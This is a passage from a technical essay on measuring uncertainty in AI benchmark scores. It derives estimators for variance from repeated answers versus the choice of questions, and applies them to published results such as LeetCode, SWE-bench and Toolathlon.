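Machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of an event and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. Many researchers add that more data can reduce only the epistemic kind. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), image models trained on larger data sets had less epistemic uncertainty, while their aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

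By these definitions, the posterior standard deviation of 4.8 points is epistemic and the luck in the next 100 answers is aleatoric. Variation in the success rate is harder to classify, but several papers on language models call it epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the law of total variance to a model's answers to prompts that contain worked examples. It classifies the variance of the expected answer between model configurations, such as temperature settings, as epistemic and the average variance within a configuration as aleatoric. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) does the same with paraphrases of a question in place of configurations. This convention would make the between-question variance in a benchmark epistemic too.

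*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses the label "epistemic" for differences between five decoding strategies, the rules by which a program picks tokens. It reports that 65% to 72% of the total uncertainty in two base models is epistemic. More samples would measure that part more accurately but would not shrink it, because the strategies really do produce different output. "Epistemic" here therefore does not mean "removable with more data".

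Wang uses nearly the opposite vocabulary. He calls the variance between questions irreducible because collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't reduce it. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the plainer names "within-prompt" and "between-prompt" variance, where each prompt is a benchmark question, and points out that adding questions reduces the contribution of both to the error in the average. So whether a source of error is reducible depends on whether the evaluator can add questions or only collect more answers to the same ones.

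*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this point with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data comes from one place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The task is to predict a label at another place, where the label equals the bit. No amount of data from the first place reduces the uncertainty about this label, but one observation from the second removes it. The standard information measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic. Similarly, if a model is tested under only one template and its success rate under another is unrelated, any number of questions under the first will give no information about its rate under the second.

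Young also examines the common practice of estimating epistemic uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. In one case, the disagreement shrinks to zero although the epistemic uncertainty remains. In another, the amount of disagreement depends on a parameter that controls the random starting values. Disagreement between training runs is therefore evidence of how much training varies, but it can be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

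The boundary between the labels also depends on what the evaluator knows. Suppose a model answers one question drawn at random from the half-hard, half-easy pool. If the evaluator doesn't know which question was drawn, the variance of the score is 0.24. Learning whether the question is hard or easy reduces this by 0.09 on average. If the evaluator also knew the seed and the exact numerical conditions, the answer would be reproducible and the remaining 0.15 would disappear too. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same point with two classes that overlap when a classifier sees one feature but may become separable when it sees a second.

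Researchers disagree on what counts as high epistemic uncertainty, even when the success rate is fixed but unknown. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers someone who is sure that a probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. This person's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible values, but close to its minimum if it means the number of values still possible, since only two remain. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) conclude that two labels are too few for all the quantities researchers want to distinguish.

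Reports of benchmark scores are clearer if they use "epistemic" only for ignorance about a stated fixed quantity, such as the average success rate over all templates, and name each kind of variation after its source. An evaluator with the 20-template design could report a standard error of 0.7 points for the long-run mean and a standard deviation of 2 points between templates. Testing more templates would shrink the standard error towards zero but leave the true standard deviation between templates unchanged. Calling both epistemic would hide that difference from someone deciding whether to run more tests or settle on one template.

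## How can each part of the variance be estimated?

An evaluator who has only one answer to each question can't separate the within-rate variance from the between-question variance. For example, three models could all average 60% on a large pool of questions. Model A has a success rate of 0.6 on every question. Model B has the rates used earlier, 0.3 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half. Model C always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. The within-rate variance of a single answer is 0.24 for A, 0.15 for B and zero for C, but adding the between-question variance brings the total to 0.24 for all three.

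If each model answers 500 randomly picked questions once, the number of right answers follows the same binomial distribution for all three, so it doesn't distinguish them. The variance of the individual results doesn't either, because a list of zeros and ones with average s has variance s(1−s), whatever success rates produced it. Asking each question twice does distinguish the models, because both answers will be right on about 36% of the questions for A, 45% for B and 60% for C.

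Testing many models once each on the same questions helps only if we make further assumptions. For example, the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. But when a strong model fails an easy question, it may have been unlucky, or the question may be unusually hard for that model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, point out that a single answer is not enough to tell which, so they collect 40 answers from each model to each question.

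### Estimates from repeated answers

Let a model answer each of n questions K times, and let q be the share of right answers on one question. The obvious estimate of p(1−p) is q(1−q), but this is too low on average. Since q has mean p and variance p(1−p)/K,

E[q(1−q)] = p − (p² + p(1−p)/K) = (1 − 1/K) p(1−p).

Multiplying by K/(K−1) removes the bias. The estimate of the within-rate variance of a single answer is therefore

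W = the mean over questions of K/(K−1) × q(1−q).

With two answers per question, W is simply half the share of questions on which one answer is right and the other wrong.

The observed rates q vary more from question to question than the true rates p do, because luck in the K answers adds W/K to their variance. Subtracting this gives the between-question variance:

B = Var(q) − W/K.

The table works through an example with five questions and four answers each. Its last column is for the shortcut described below.

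| Question | Right answers out of 4 | q | q(1−q) | 4/3 × q(1−q) | Estimated pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

W is 0.10. The squared distances of the q values from 0.60 average 0.165, so B is 0.165 − 0.10/4, or 0.14. The two parts add up to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4, as it must be. The intraclass correlation is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58.

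The standard error for the fixed-question target is the square root of W/(nK), which is 7 points here. For the new-question target, it is the square root of Var(q)/n, or 18 points. That formula uses Var(q) rather than B because the score still contains some sampling noise after averaging four answers per question. Both figures are rough because there are only five questions.

Statisticians often divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n to estimate the variance of a wider population. This would raise B from 0.14 to 0.18 in the example, but makes little difference on a benchmark with hundreds of questions. Wang found that such corrections for n increased the error of his estimates. The correction for K matters much more. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, he drew five answers per question from a stock of about 1,000 and estimated the between-question variance of the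 difference between two models. Without the correction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The bias has the same direction on every question, so adding questions doesn't average it out.

Two answers per question can be enough if there are many questions. Model B would have one right and one wrong answer on about 30% of questions. With 500 questions, this share has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the evaluator would estimate W as 0.15 with a standard error of 0.01.

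*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) gives counts from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and programming tasks that AI agents do with real software. Each of 22 models tried each task three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 1,485 failed every time, 267 succeeded once, 248 succeeded twice and 286 succeeded every time. The average success rate is 23.6%, so the total variance of a single result is 0.180. For each of the 515 combinations with mixed results, q(1−q) is 2/9, or 1/3 after the correction for K. The other combinations have a value of zero. W is therefore 515/(3 × 2,286), or 0.075, which leaves 0.105 for differences between combinations. This remainder includes differences between models as well as between tasks, so it is not the between-question variance of any one model.

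### A shortcut through pass@2

Papers often leave out question-level results but report pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. This is enough to recover the within-rate variance. A model with success rate p fails twice in a row with probability (1−p)², so

pass@2 = E[1 − (1−p)²] = E[2p − p²] = E[p] + E[p(1−p)].

Since pass@1 is E[p],

E[p(1−p)] = pass@2 − pass@1.

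A second attempt raises the success rate only when the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, which has probability (1−p)p.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a question succeed, averaged over questions. If p is a question's underlying success rate, pass^2 is E[p²] and pass@1 is E[p], so the between-question variance is pass^2 − (pass@1)².

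*τ-bench* estimates pass@k from c successes in K attempts as the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain at least one success. For question 4 in the table, three of the six possible pairs include the one right answer, which gives 0.5. The average pass@2 over the five questions is 0.7, and subtracting the pass@1 of 0.6 gives 0.10 again. The results match because, for every question, the estimated pass@2 minus c/K equals K/(K−1) × q(1−q). The average pass^2 is 0.5, and subtracting 0.36 gives the same B of 0.14.

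Replacing p with q in the formula for pass@2 would bring back the bias. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) show in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that this substitution makes pass^k too high and the average of pass@1 to pass@k too low. They fit a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates to estimate these measures for k larger than the number of attempts. But when there were at least k attempts, counting selections was more accurate than the fitted mixture in all six of their comparisons. The variance split needs only k = 2, so an evaluator with two or more answers per question doesn't have to assume any shape for the distribution of rates.

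If a paper gives pass@3 and pass^3 instead, W is a third of the difference between them, because 1 − (1−p)³ − p³ = 3p(1−p). *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), the paper that introduced Toolathlon, reports an average success rate of 38.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. W is therefore 0.105. The total variance is 0.386 × 0.614, or 0.237, so B is 0.132.

### Why a few run scores are a poor guide

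Another common method is to run the whole benchmark several times and calculate the variance of the run scores. If the runs differ only by chance in the answers, this variance estimates W/n, the variance of a single run's score on fixed questions. The estimate is unbiased but very imprecise.

Wang compared the two methods by simulating five answers to each of 100 questions, with a success rate of 0.5 on every question. Over 10,000 simulations, the estimates from the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimates from question-level results. The standard error is about 71% of the true variance when using run scores and 3% when using question-level results. The question-level method is more precise because it compares five answers on each of 100 questions, while the run scores provide only five numbers.

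Question-level data helps most when the success rate is 0.5. If every rate were 0.1, the ratio would be about 33 rather than 500, which is still a large gain from data the evaluator already has.

The question-level method assumes that luck on different questions is independent. Wang notes that this holds for the random seeds used to generate answers but not for training seeds, because a training run affects all the questions together. When training seeds differ, run scores therefore vary more than the question-level method predicts, and the excess gives an estimate of the shared-condition variance.

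### Estimating the shared-condition variance

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) turns this excess into an unbiased estimator. Jordan developed it for image classifiers trained repeatedly with different seeds, but it also applies to prompt templates or any other condition that changes from run to run.

Let Yᵢ be the result on question i in a run, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The run's score S is the average of the n results, so its variance over runs is

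Var(S) = (1/n²) × [the sum of the n variances Var(Yᵢ) + the sum of the n(n−1) covariances Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)].

If luck is independent between questions, two results in the same run can be correlated only through the shared condition. Let V be the shared-condition variance, meaning the variance of the average success rate over the whole pool of questions. The variance of an average over a very large pool is the average covariance between its members, so two randomly picked questions have an expected covariance of V. On average over samples of questions,

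Var(S) = (average Var(Yᵢ))/n + (1 − 1/n)V.

Solving for V gives Jordan's estimator:

V = n/(n−1) × [Var(S) − (1/n²) × the sum of Var(Yᵢ)].

The subtracted term is the variance that the run scores would have if the results on different questions were independent. With C runs, the evaluator estimates each Var(Yᵢ) as C/(C−1) × f(1−f), where f is the share of runs that got question i right, and divides by C − 1 when estimating the variance of the run scores. The result equals the average covariance over all pairs of questions. Jordan's appendix also gives a formula in terms of pairs, but it counts every pair twice, so its result is twice as large.

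In the earlier example of a shared rate with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores on 500 questions have a variance of 0.000879. If the results were independent, the variance would be 0.00048. The difference, multiplied by 500/499, is 0.0004. Its square root is 0.02, which matches the shared rate's standard deviation of 2 points.

The evaluator needs to subtract the question-level variance, not the binomial s(1−s)/n. In the earlier example with 250 hard and 250 easy questions, a template shift with a standard deviation of 1.3 points makes the scores vary as much as the binomial formula predicts. Subtracting the binomial variance of 0.00048 would leave nothing, and the evaluator would conclude that templates don't matter. Subtracting the question-level variance of 0.0003 recovers the 1.3 points.

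Tironi and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of success rates across prompts by assuming that each prompt has a single success rate and that its number of correct answers is binomial. On three benchmarks, their estimates had 46% less error on average than those from a comparable method based on a Rasch-type model. They acknowledge that their approach ignores that some questions are harder than others whatever the prompt. If every prompt gets the same long list of questions, the binomial assumption overestimates the share of the variation due to luck and underestimates the share due to the prompts.

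Jordan's estimator doesn't distinguish luck from effects that a condition has on individual questions, since both average out over a long benchmark. To separate them, the evaluator needs several answers to each question under each condition. The within-rate variance is then the mean of K/(K−1) × q(1−q) over all question-condition pairs, where q is the fraction of the K answers that are correct. Subtracting the within-rate variance from the average Var(Yᵢ) leaves the variance of a question's success rate across conditions, and subtracting V from this remainder leaves the question-specific part.

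### The split-half check

Jordan also used a check that requires no noise formula. He split a test set of 10,000 images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, scored every trained classifier on both, and looked at whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The two scores are correlated across runs if some runs are better overall, and uncorrelated if the runs differ only by independent luck.

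The covariance between the half-scores estimates V, because every pair it compares consists of two different questions. The correlation is easier to picture, but it depends on the length of the benchmark. If all questions in a run have the same success rate, and that rate varies between runs with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the expected correlation is only 0.29 with 250 questions in each half, but 0.89 with 5,000. A weak correlation on a short benchmark is therefore not evidence that the underlying shift is small.

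Related questions, such as those about the same passage, should go into the same half. Otherwise a template that makes one passage easier could raise both half-scores and look like a shift of the whole run.

### How many conditions are enough?

The precision of all these estimates of V depends on the number of conditions tested, and adding questions can't make up for having too few conditions. If run scores roughly follow a normal distribution, their estimated variance from C runs has a relative standard error of about √(2/(C−1)). That is 71% for five runs, 47% for ten, 26% for 30 and 14% for 100. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

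These percentages refer to the total variance of the run scores. The relative error of V is larger, because V is what is left after subtracting the noise. With 500 questions and a shared standard deviation of 2 points, the total is about 2.2 times V, so the standard error of V estimated from five runs is about 155% of V. Around 30% of such experiments would produce a negative estimate. Evaluators should report negative estimates, perhaps with an upper limit, because replacing them with zero makes the average over many experiments too high.

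In this example, the evaluator would need about 156 templates with 500 questions each to reduce the relative standard error of V to 25%. With 10,000 questions each, 37 templates would be enough, because there is much less noise to subtract. Even an infinitely long benchmark would need 33 templates.

### What an overdispersion parameter measures

Some researchers fit a statistical model with a parameter for extra variation to the results of many AI models on many questions. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek start from the Rasch model, which predicts a success rate for each combination of AI model and question. A binomial version assumes that repeated answers succeed at exactly this rate. Their beta-binomial version instead draws the actual rate for each combination from a beta distribution around the prediction, with a single parameter, κ (kappa), controlling the spread.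 The drawn rates have variance p(1−p)/(κ+1) around a predicted rate p, so when κ is small, many lie far from the prediction.

The beta-binomial version fitted much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. It increased the uncertainty but left the rankings stable, with a correlation of at least 0.995. Buran and Čadek describe the results as consistent with high overdispersion and say repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts.

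*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in more detail. Ten AI models searched source code for 95 known security vulnerabilities, making four passes with a generated briefing on the code and four without. The researchers fitted four statistical models and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit, measured by expected log predictive density (higher is better). The table shows how far each statistical model fell short of the best one, with standard errors in brackets.

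| Model of the expected rate | Shortfall of the binomial version | Shortfall of the beta-binomial version |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 155.0 (21.4) | None (best of the four) |
| Rasch with discrimination | 110.4 (21.1) | 5.6 (6.3) |

Simecek and colleagues conclude that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. (They also write that a small κ means that passes agree less than independent coin flips would. The direction is the opposite, since passes that share an extreme rate agree more.)

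κ acts separately on each combination of model and question, and the fit uses only the number of successes in each combination, not which pass they came from. κ therefore doesn't measure whether whole runs shift up and down together. The extra spread may simply mean that the Rasch model predicts some rates wrongly.

For example, one model has a success rate of 0.9 on a geometry question and 0.1 on an algebra question, while another has 0.1 and 0.9. The models have equal ability overall and the questions are equally difficult, so the Rasch model predicts 0.5 for all four combinations. With four answers per combination, the observed rates have a variance of 0.1825 around 0.5, almost three times the binomial value of 0.0625. A beta-binomial would match this with a κ of about 0.56, which implies very strong overdispersion, even though every rate is constant and every answer is independent. The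 score of a whole run on the two questions has a variance of 0.045, which is less than the binomial value of 0.125.

The results of HoF-Bench suggest that part of what looked like overdispersion was a poor description of the expected rates. The "discrimination" parameter in the table allows some vulnerabilities to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Adding it to the binomial version closed about 45 points of the 155-point gap, while adding it to the beta-binomial version gained nothing.

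Another result suggests more directly that models differ in which vulnerabilities they find. Four passes of the strongest model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, whereas one pass from each of the four leading models would find an expected 68. Under the Rasch model with independent passes, the strongest model has the highest success rate on every vulnerability, so four passes of it should find at least as many in expectation as one pass from each of the four. The difference of three is small, but it appears both with and without the briefing.

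The published summaries for Toolathlon can be used to test whether task results within a run tend to rise or fall together. *The Tool Decathlon* gives the standard deviation of three run scores for each of 17 models, along with pass@3 and pass^3. If task results within a run were independent, the variance of the run scores would be a third of the difference between pass@3 and pass^3, divided by the 108 tasks. This averages 6.5 squared percentage points over the 17 models.

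The published standard deviations appear to use a divisor of 3 instead of 2, since several would be impossible with a divisor of 2 when every score is a multiple of 1/108. With this corrected, the variance of the run scores averages 5.2 squared points, slightly below the prediction. So the run scores show no sign of a common shift, even though this is one of the two benchmarks where the beta-binomial fitted much better. The extra spread that Buran and Čadek found there probably comes from particular models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks.

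If models have different strengths, a new selection of tasks could change the gap between two agents by more than the Rasch model predicts, so an error bar for new tasks should be wider. These differences would not make scores vary more when the same tasks are rerun.

The Toolathlon test has limited power because three runs per model give a very imprecise estimate of the variance. Averaged over 17 models, the observed variance still has a standard error of about 1.6 squared points, so a common shift with a standard deviation of a little over one percentage point could go undetected. The runs also all used one set-up, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a different prompt.

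## How much variance comes from repeated answers, and how much from the choice of questions?

A single model's score on new questions usually varies more with the choice of questions than with chance in the model's answers. When two similar models answer the same questions, chance in their answers usually accounts for more of the variance in the gap between their scores. Two large sets of measurements seem to disagree about which source of variance is larger, mainly because one covers single scores and the other gaps.

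### The score of a single model

Zhou and colleagues had each of their 16 models attempt the 99 LeetCode problems five times under a detailed prompt and five times under a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 results. They set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. LeetCode's judge ran each program against hidden tests, and only an "accepted" verdict counted as correct. The medians below exclude two models whose settings differed from the rest. All figures are for the detailed prompt unless stated otherwise.

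GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 59.6%. The within-rate variance of a single answer was 0.055 and the between-question variance was 0.188, so the questions accounted for 78% of the total. This share, the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.744. Most of the variance came from the questions because, on average, a model got the same result every time on about 80% of them.

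Measurements of AI agents on longer programming tasks give a similar split. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix, and Wang reports a typical standard error of 2.2 points for one model's score on it. The choice of questions alone would give a standard error of 1.8 points. Because variances add rather than standard errors, the choice of questions accounts for 1.8²/2.2², or 67%, of the total variance.

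Pooling all five answers per problem into one binomial interval ignores this split, so the interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, while the correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set. When Zhou and colleagues simulated data resembling three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, but almost always contained the average for the fixed set.

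Pooling is just as misleading in a test of whether one model beats another. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers the extreme case where every rerun gives identical results. Suppose model A alone is right on eight of 30 questions and model B alone is right on three. A standard binomial test on those 11 disagreements gives a p-value of about 0.23, so a gap this large would often arise by chance. Copying the same results ten times turns the counts into 80 and 30, and the p-value falls to a few in a million, though the copies add no information. This matters in practice because evaluators repeat small benchmarks most. In late 2025 Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran the 30 questions of AIME 2025 ten times and the more than 12,000 questions of the knowledge test MMLU-Pro once.

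### What repetition can buy

With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the score for the new-question target is (B + W/K)/n, where W is again the within-rate variance of a single answer and B the between-question variance. Unlimited repetition removes W and leaves B/n, so it can divide the variance of a single run by at most

(B + W)/B = 1 + W/B,

which is also 1 divided by the intraclass correlation.

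Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling. Its median across models was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so endless repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. Five answers per problem would narrow the median model's interval by about 11%. For that model, asking roughly 133 problems once each, instead of 99, would give the same precision as endless repetition.

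The ceiling barely changed with the prompt, and its median was 1.29 with the minimal prompt. It would probably be higher on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. Some of W came from the judge rather than the models. About 7% of the programs exceeded the time limit, and the same code can finish within the limit or exceed it depending on the judge's timing.

New problems cost money, however, and an evaluator has to set that cost against the cost of extra answers. Let a new, checked problem cost c and an answer cost a. A budget M then pays for n = M/(c + Ka) problems with K answers each. Substituting this into the variance gives

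(B + W/K)(c + Ka)/M = (Bc + Wa + KBa + Wc/K)/M.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

K = √(Wc/(Ba)).

Zhou and colleagues put W/B at 0.28, the ratio of the median components, so the best number of answers per problem, K, is 0.53√(c/a). If writing and checking a problem costs 100 times as much as an answer, about five answers per problem is best. The formula gives K = 1 when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, but because K must be a whole number, two answers are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much. If new problems are free, one answer per problem is always best.

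An evaluator doesn't need to know the costs precisely. Five answers per problem give an interval only 1.3% wider than the narrowest possible one when the optimum is 16 answers, and 9% wider when the optimum is 1.6.

On this benchmark, the stronger reason to collect repeated answers is that W and B can't be estimated without them. With one answer per problem, an evaluator can still compute an interval for new problems from the spread of the results, but not the narrower interval for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per problem, but this gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. When they used two or three answers on half of the problems, their estimate differed from the ceiling on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, which is large given that the median ceiling exceeds 1 by only 0.34.

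### The gap between two models

Many evaluations exist to compare models, and repetition is worth much more there. Suppose models A and B each answer the same randomly picked question once, with success rates p and q. Wang applies the law of total variance to the difference between the two results:

Var(difference) = Var(p − q) + E[p(1−p)] + E[q(1−q)].

The first term is the question part, where difficulty shared by both models cancels out, as in Miller's example. The other two terms are the answer part. They add together because luck in A's answer is independent of luck in B's.

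If both models have a success rate of 0.3 on the hard half of the pool and 0.9 on the easy half, the difference p − q is zero on every question, so the question part of the gap's variance is zero. The answer part is 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.30. The choice of questions therefore accounts for none of the variance of the gap, although it accounts for 38% of the variance of either model's score.

Real models come close to this. Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, and found that the variance from repeated answers usually exceeds the variance from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from answers was typically about twice the standard error from questions. His figures for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a related set of 731 tasks, show how much the split differs between one model's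 score and the gap between two models. The answers column is calculated from the other two by subtracting variances.

| Benchmark and quantity | Standard error (points) | From questions | From answers | Questions' share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one score | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified, gap between two models | 1.9 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, one score | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 66% |
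| SWE-bench Pro, gap between two models | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3% |

The 150 models behind these figures appear to be mostly checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints of the same model have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions should be larger for models from different developers. Wang also does not account for groups of related questions, although several SWE-bench tasks can come from the same software project.

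For these models, repeated answers can reduce the variance of a single score on SWE-bench Verified by a factor of at most about 1.5, but the variance of the gap between two scores by a factor of up to about 75. Collecting five answers per task from each model instead of one reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.9 points to 0.9. Applied to the gap, the cost formula gives a best plan of about nine answers per task from each model, even if a new task costs only as much as one answer from each.

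Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable if the evaluator asks each question once and doesn't pair the models' results by question. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers to each question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

In a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the paired gap between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

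Rerunning the same questions can't measure the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Wang imagines two models that can answer only the questions that leaked into their training data, with each of 100 questions having a one-half probability of leaking to each model. Their scores would be the same on every rerun, so a 5-point lead would never change. But if the leaks are independent, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 7 points from chance alone.

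Averaging also shows only which model has the higher average success rate, which may not be what a user needs to know. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and another has a 61% chance. Enough answers will show that the second is better. But if we sample many answers to each question and take the majority answer, both models will score close to 100%.

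### A rule of thumb for gaps

Wang found that the variance of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to p(1−p)/n, the binomial variance of one model's score. An evaluator can therefore use one model's binomial standard error for the gap, without the factor of √2 that applies when the two scores are independent. For two models near 60% on 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is then 2.2 points rather than 3.1.

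To explain the rule, he supposes that success rates on different questions follow a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the average rate. This distribution is U-shaped, with many rates near 0 and 1, and the variance of repeated answers to the same question averages m(1−m)/2. If two models have the same rate on every question, the choice of questions adds no variance to the gap between their scores, and repeated answers add twice m(1−m)/2, or m(1−m). For a single score, the intraclass correlation is exactly one half, so the choice of questions contributes as much variance as repeated answers do.

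The rule has exceptions, such as models that score little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests like MMLU. The gaps between these models' scores vary more than the rule predicts, nearly as much as if their results were independent. Wang also plots only pairs of models whose scores lie within five standard errors of each other, since larger differences are not in doubt, so the rule is a guide for close comparisons.

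### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that collecting repeated answers helps little, while Wang concludes that it can make a comparison much more precise. The two studies disagree less about single scores, where the choice of questions accounts for a median of 74% of the variance in one study and 67% on SWE-bench Verified in the other.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models on the LeetCode data. They repeatedly drew a new sample of problems, the same for both models, and then resampled each model's answers. In their ranking of 16 models, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs could not be told apart at the 95% level. For instance, GPT-4.1 beat the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in only 57% of the samples. The other three pairs were about 7 to 8 points apart.

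For those three pairs, the paper gives the probability that the leading model is ahead. If the resampled gaps are approximately normal, we can use this probability to roughly estimate how much of the variance in each gap comes from the choice of questions.

| Pair | Question part with separate problem sets | Question part with the same problems | Answer part, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
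| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Turbo | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Comparing two models on the same problems removes between three fifths and four fifths of the variance from the choice of questions. In two of the three pairs, the remainder is smaller than the variance from repeated answers, as Wang would predict, even at a temperature of 0.3. But with five answers per problem, the variance from repeated answers falls to a fifth of the figure shown, and the choice of questions is again the larger source. Collecting more answers per problem would therefore hardly help to separate these models on new problems.

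The count of 12 unresolved pairs applies when the scores are used to predict results on a new set of questions. For the average on these 99 problems, the variance from the choice of questions drops out, and the published within-rate variances leave only six of the 15 pairs closer than 1.96 standard errors. Qwen-Plus's 4.0-point lead over GPT-4.1, for example, is resolved, with a standard error of 1.5.

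Temperature accounts for some of the remaining difference. Wang measured gaps on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. The question part was larger than the answer part at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, though the total hardly changed. Across benchmarks, he found that the answer part tends to be the larger one at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, which are closer to normal use.

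The total variance can stay the same when the temperature changes because each answer is scored right or wrong. The squared difference between two models' results on a question is 1 if they disagree, meaning exactly one is right, and 0 otherwise, so the total variance is the share of questions on which they disagree minus the square of the average gap. At a low temperature, the models may disagree just as often but on the same questions each time, so the disagreements count towards the variance from the choice of questions. The rate of disagreement need not stay constant, however. Wang notes an exception for answers with written-out reasoning, and says that more data is needed to tell how far the pattern extends.

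### Do agents vary more than luck allows?

Agents take many steps per task, so small differences between runs can grow more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect by running six agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combined one of three models with one of two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Every agent made ten complete runs at its recommended temperature and ten at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

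The best and worst runs of the same agent with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues correctly warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise, but this doesn't mean that binomial error bars are too narrow. The table compares the observed standard deviation of the ten run scores with the binomial value for 500 tasks.

| Agent (model, scaffold) | Score, recommended temperature | Observed deviation | Binomial | Score, temperature zero | Observed deviation | Binomial |
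|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

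All 12 observed deviations are below the binomial value, as expected when the same tasks are rerun. On average, the observed variance is about half the binomial variance.

Low figures alone don't rule out a shift shared by all tasks in a run, since fixed tasks can mask it. Checking for one requires the within-rate variance W. The paper gives pass@5 and pass^5 for two of the agents, and these are enough to narrow W down without assuming any shape for the distribution of success rates. Write w for p(1−p) on one task. Then

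1 − (1−p)⁵ − p⁵ = 5w − 5w²,

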